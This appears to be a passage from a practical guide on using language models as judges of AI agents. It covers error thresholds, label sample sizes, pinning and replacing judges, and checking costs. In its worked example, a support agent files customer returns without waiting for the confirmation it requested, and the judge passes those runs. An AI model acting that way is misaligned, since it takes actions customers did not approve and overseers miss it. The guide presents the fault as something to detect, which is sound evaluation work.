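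*Build an expert judge*, a guide on Google's Chrome for Developers site, advises teams to ask whether a missed failure or a false alarm is worse. For toxic text, it recommends aiming to catch every failure and accepting more false alarms. But a judge that rejects everything catches every failure, so a team should also set a minimum share of good runs that the judge must pass.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a rejection. Netflix uses a judge to check the one-sentence reasons its app gives for recommending a show, and discards any that look doubtful, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a Netflix post. A viewer loses little when a reason is missing, but a shop that held back every doubtful refund would need staff to handle them.

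### Publishing a ranking

Readers of a public ranking usually can't inspect the outputs, so they depend on the publisher to show how much the judges affected the result. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) warns that Elo-style ratings can turn verdicts that don't follow the rubric into a neat ranking. It proposes measuring *schematic adherence*, how far a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate criteria. If a judge scores two reports equally on every criterion but consistently prefers one of them, something outside the rubric is deciding the verdict.

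A publisher can also decline to rank systems that it can't tell apart. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) describes a commercial benchmark that ranks a model on a task only if the margin of error on its average score is at most 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. About 74% of the results fail this test. On the same benchmark, the answer shown first scored 7.87 on average and the one shown last scored 7.73. This 0.14-point difference is most of the permitted margin, so the publisher also has to vary the order of the answers.

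### Enough failures among the labels

A judge that does well on a prepared test can do badly on real traffic. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models and found that several agreed closely with human labels when given a suitable prompt. But one person labelled all 534 cases, and the test sets contained similar numbers of good and bad outputs. If a judge is 90% accurate on both kinds of output, about 90% of the outputs it flags as bad in such a set are actually bad. If only 2% of a product's real runs fail, that share drops to about 16%.

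The labeled runs should therefore come from the product's own traffic, and the number of failed runs among them matters more than the total. The table shows what a team can conclude if the judge catches every failed run in its test.

| Bad runs, all caught | Lowest specificity still plausible | Random runs to read if 10% fail | Random runs to read if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 50 | 250 |
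| 10 | 74% | 100 | 500 |
| 20 | 86% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 59 | 95% | 590 | 2,950 |

A Chrome for Developers guide suggests using 30 to 50 expert labels, then running a final test on 15 to 20 new ones. This is a sensible way to check whether a rubric works, but if a tenth of the runs fail, 50 labels include only about five failures. A judge that misses almost half of all failures could still catch those five. The guide also recommends resampling the labels ten times to check that a high score isn't luck, but this can't make up for having so few failures, because a judge that caught all five will catch them in every resample.

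A team can find failures faster by looking at complaints, repeated attempts and unusually long conversations, as Husain and Shankar suggest. The failures found this way are useful for testing whether a judge recognises a bad run. The team should keep them separate from the random sample it uses to estimate failure rates, because complaints leave out the mistakes that customers don't notice.

Husain and Shankar prefer to let one expert who understands the users make the decisions, which is quick and gives the judge a consistent standard. The Chrome guide warns that a judge built this way inherits the expert's biases. It recommends having at least three experts, who should agree with a kappa of at least 0.61 before anyone tunes the judge. One expert is probably enough for a team that wants to improve its own product, but a supplier who loses a contract could reasonably object to a single reviewer.

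Models can speed up labelling, but they may make the labels less independent. For a judge of show synopses, Netflix first went through eight rounds of about 50 synopses each to settle what the rubric meant, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Netflix — Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Several writers then scored each synopsis, a model combined their scores into a label, and writers reviewed the cases where there was large disagreement. This produced about 600 labelled synopses. The Chrome guide suggests having a model draft the labels and asking experts to correct them. But a model's explanation can sway people, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4, so reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the model's.

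### From verdicts to refunds and complaints

A human label is only a reviewer's opinion of a run. A shop also wants to know whether the customer had to write again, complained, or received money that the policy doesn't allow. It can store the judge's verdicts and compare them with these outcomes a few weeks later. If 4% of customers return with the same problem after a run that the judge passed, and 12% after one that it failed, the verdicts help predict repeat contacts. If both figures are 8%, they don't, however well the judge agrees with reviewers. The shop should track several outcomes together, since an agent that refunds everyone will get few complaints but will also make payments that the policy doesn't allow.

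Netflix's synopsis judge had more than 85% agreement with expert writers, according to daily.dev's summary. Netflix also compared the judge's scores with what viewers did. Synopses with higher scores had a larger share of viewers who started watching and a smaller share who soon stopped. This supports the judge, but it doesn't prove that rewriting a synopsis to get a higher score would win viewers, because more popular shows might have better synopses.

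An experiment can settle whether real users respond as predicted. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using judges and other tests to discard weak candidates, then trying the rest on users. Outsiders may learn little from such experiments if the company withholds the numbers. FORSMILE points out that Netflix mentioned a statistically significant difference for the judge that checks recommendation reasons, but not how much more people watched.

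### When the judge changes

A judge's verdicts can change when someone edits a shared setting for the sake of a different judge. In Langfuse, an engineer who changes the project's default model to make one refund judge cheaper also changes the model for every other judge that uses the default. Each edit to a rubric creates a new version of the judge, and the rules that grade live traffic switch to the latest version automatically.

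*Pinning* a judge means fixing everything that affects its verdict, including the exact model version, the prompt, the rubric, the material it receives and the scoring rule. In Langfuse, a team can start by assigning each judge a dedicated model. The team should also store the judge's version with every score, so that nobody unknowingly compares scores from different judges. Pinning only delays a change of judge, because suppliers eventually retire old models.

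To replace a judge safely, a team can do the following:

1. Create the new judge separately, without connecting it to live traffic.
2. Have the old and new judges grade the same saved runs, including known failures with human labels.
3. Compare their sensitivity and specificity, separately for each agent if the scores will feed a comparison.
4. Reset any thresholds, mark the change on the dashboard, and keep the old version in case the new one causes trouble.

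A severity threshold chosen for one judge model may not suit another, because some models score more severely. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, had models score 2,904 transcripts from datasets of coding sessions with planted failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more severely than Claude's Sonnet and Opus models. If a team has a person review every run scored above a certain severity, switching the judge from Gemini to Claude could reduce the number of runs reviewed even though the agent fails just as often.

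A pinned judge can also become outdated, because the agent, its customers and the company's policy all change. Netflix has people regrade about 300 recommendation reasons a week, and retunes the judge if it has drifted. If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of cases, a sample of 300 measures the disagreement rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. That is enough to quickly detect a jump to 20%, but not a slow drift from 10% to 11%. When the judge makes a mistake, another model proposes new wording for the rubric. A person must approve the change before it takes effect, and Netflix can restore the previous version immediately.

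Husain and Shankar suggest that most teams read at least 100 fresh transcripts every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 in the weeks between, with an extra review after any incident or change of model.

### Google's advice and its gaps

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three parts:

- Stability: grade the same output several times and measure how much the score varies. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
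- Agreement with people: use a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa.
- Several judges: give each criterion to a separate judge, and have at least two different models grade the same output to detect when their scores diverge.

In Norman and colleagues' tests, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. But kappa combines false passes and false alarms in one number, and a company about to let an agent issue refunds needs a separate false-pass rate.

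Google also suggests that agreement between models can help a team spot deteriorating grades without immediate human review. This should work when one judge changes and the others don't. It doesn't work when they all misread the same new kind of failure, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes. In an Amazon article, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose verdicts closely track each other's. That stops near-copies from outvoting an independent judge, but it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

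As Lagonsin reports it, the advice doesn't include separate error rates for each system in a comparison, a check of the records an agent changed, or any link to real outcomes. Google's Chrome guide treats missed failures separately and recommends realigning the judge when its model changes. But it covers grading a single product, so it doesn't address unequal errors between two suppliers either. On Microsoft's blog, jamesasher (2026) similarly recommends aligning a judge with subject experts and reducing its systematic biases. Anthropic's guide also recommends code checks wherever possible.

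### Whether the checking costs more than it saves

This reading takes time, which weakens the main reason for using a judge. In their own projects, Husain and Shankar spent 60% to 80% of development time on evaluation and studying errors. The case for a judge is often weak when a team has only one decision to make. Having people grade 400 runs costs only about $2,300, so a team that needs a single success rate may not need a judge.

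The calculation changes when grading never stops. Take a shop with 100,000 runs a month, and assume ten minutes per transcript at $35 an hour:

| Work | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| People read every run | $583,000 |
| A judge applies six criteria to every run | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| People read 100 runs every four weeks and 15 in each other week | About $900 |

The checks add 1.5% to 15% to the cost of the judge. If the readers were medical experts at $500 an hour, the checks would cost about $13,000 a month. That could be more than the judge itself costs, but it is a tiny fraction of what those experts would charge to read everything.

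### Two support agents three points apart

Suppose a shop is choosing between agent A, built on a Claude model, and agent B, built on a GPT model. Both attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Code checks the refunds in the database, and a Gemini judge grades the conversations. The two checks together pass 81% of A's runs and 78% of B's.

Both agents pass on 720 tasks, only A on 90, and only B on 60. These counts give A a lead of 3 points with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two agents had attempted different tasks, the margin would have been about 3.5 points and the lead could easily have been noise.

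The judge could still have produced this result by making more errors on one agent's runs than on the other's. The shop picks 150 of the tasks at random and has people read both agents' runs without seeing which agent produced them or how the judge graded them. Reading these 300 runs takes 50 hours and costs $1,750.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people found good | 116 of 150 | 125 of 150 |
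| Good runs that passed | 105 of 116 | 112 of 125 |
| Bad runs that passed | 17 of 34 | 5 of 25 |

The judge passed half of A's failures but only a fifth of B's. This 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it is probably real, and it is far larger than A's lead in the judge's scores. By the human labels, B is ahead by 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6.

The reviewers then look at the 17 bad runs from A that passed. In 12 of them, A asks the customer to confirm the return but files it without waiting for a reply, and the judge counts the question as confirmation. A program can detect this fault by checking for a customer message between the question and the return, so the shop runs that check on all 2,000 runs. If the fault is as common there as in the sample, about 80 of A's passes and 7 of B's become fails, which lowers A to 73% and B to 77%. B now leads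 by about 4 points, more than chance would usually produce. The remaining false passes, 5 of 22 for A and 4 of 24 for B, show no clear difference, but the samples are too small to rule one out.

The shop can choose B on this evidence. It could also ask A's developers to make the agent wait for an answer, but then it would have to repeat the comparison with new runs.

If both agents had received false passes at similar rates, 150 tasks would have been too few to confirm a lead of 3 points. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 640 tasks, or 1,280 transcripts, and cost around $7,500. The shop might reasonably treat the agents as tied and choose the cheaper one. Or it could assign customers to the two agents at random and count how many write again about the same problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 8% to 7%, it would need about 11,000 customers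 per agent, but nobody would have to read their transcripts.
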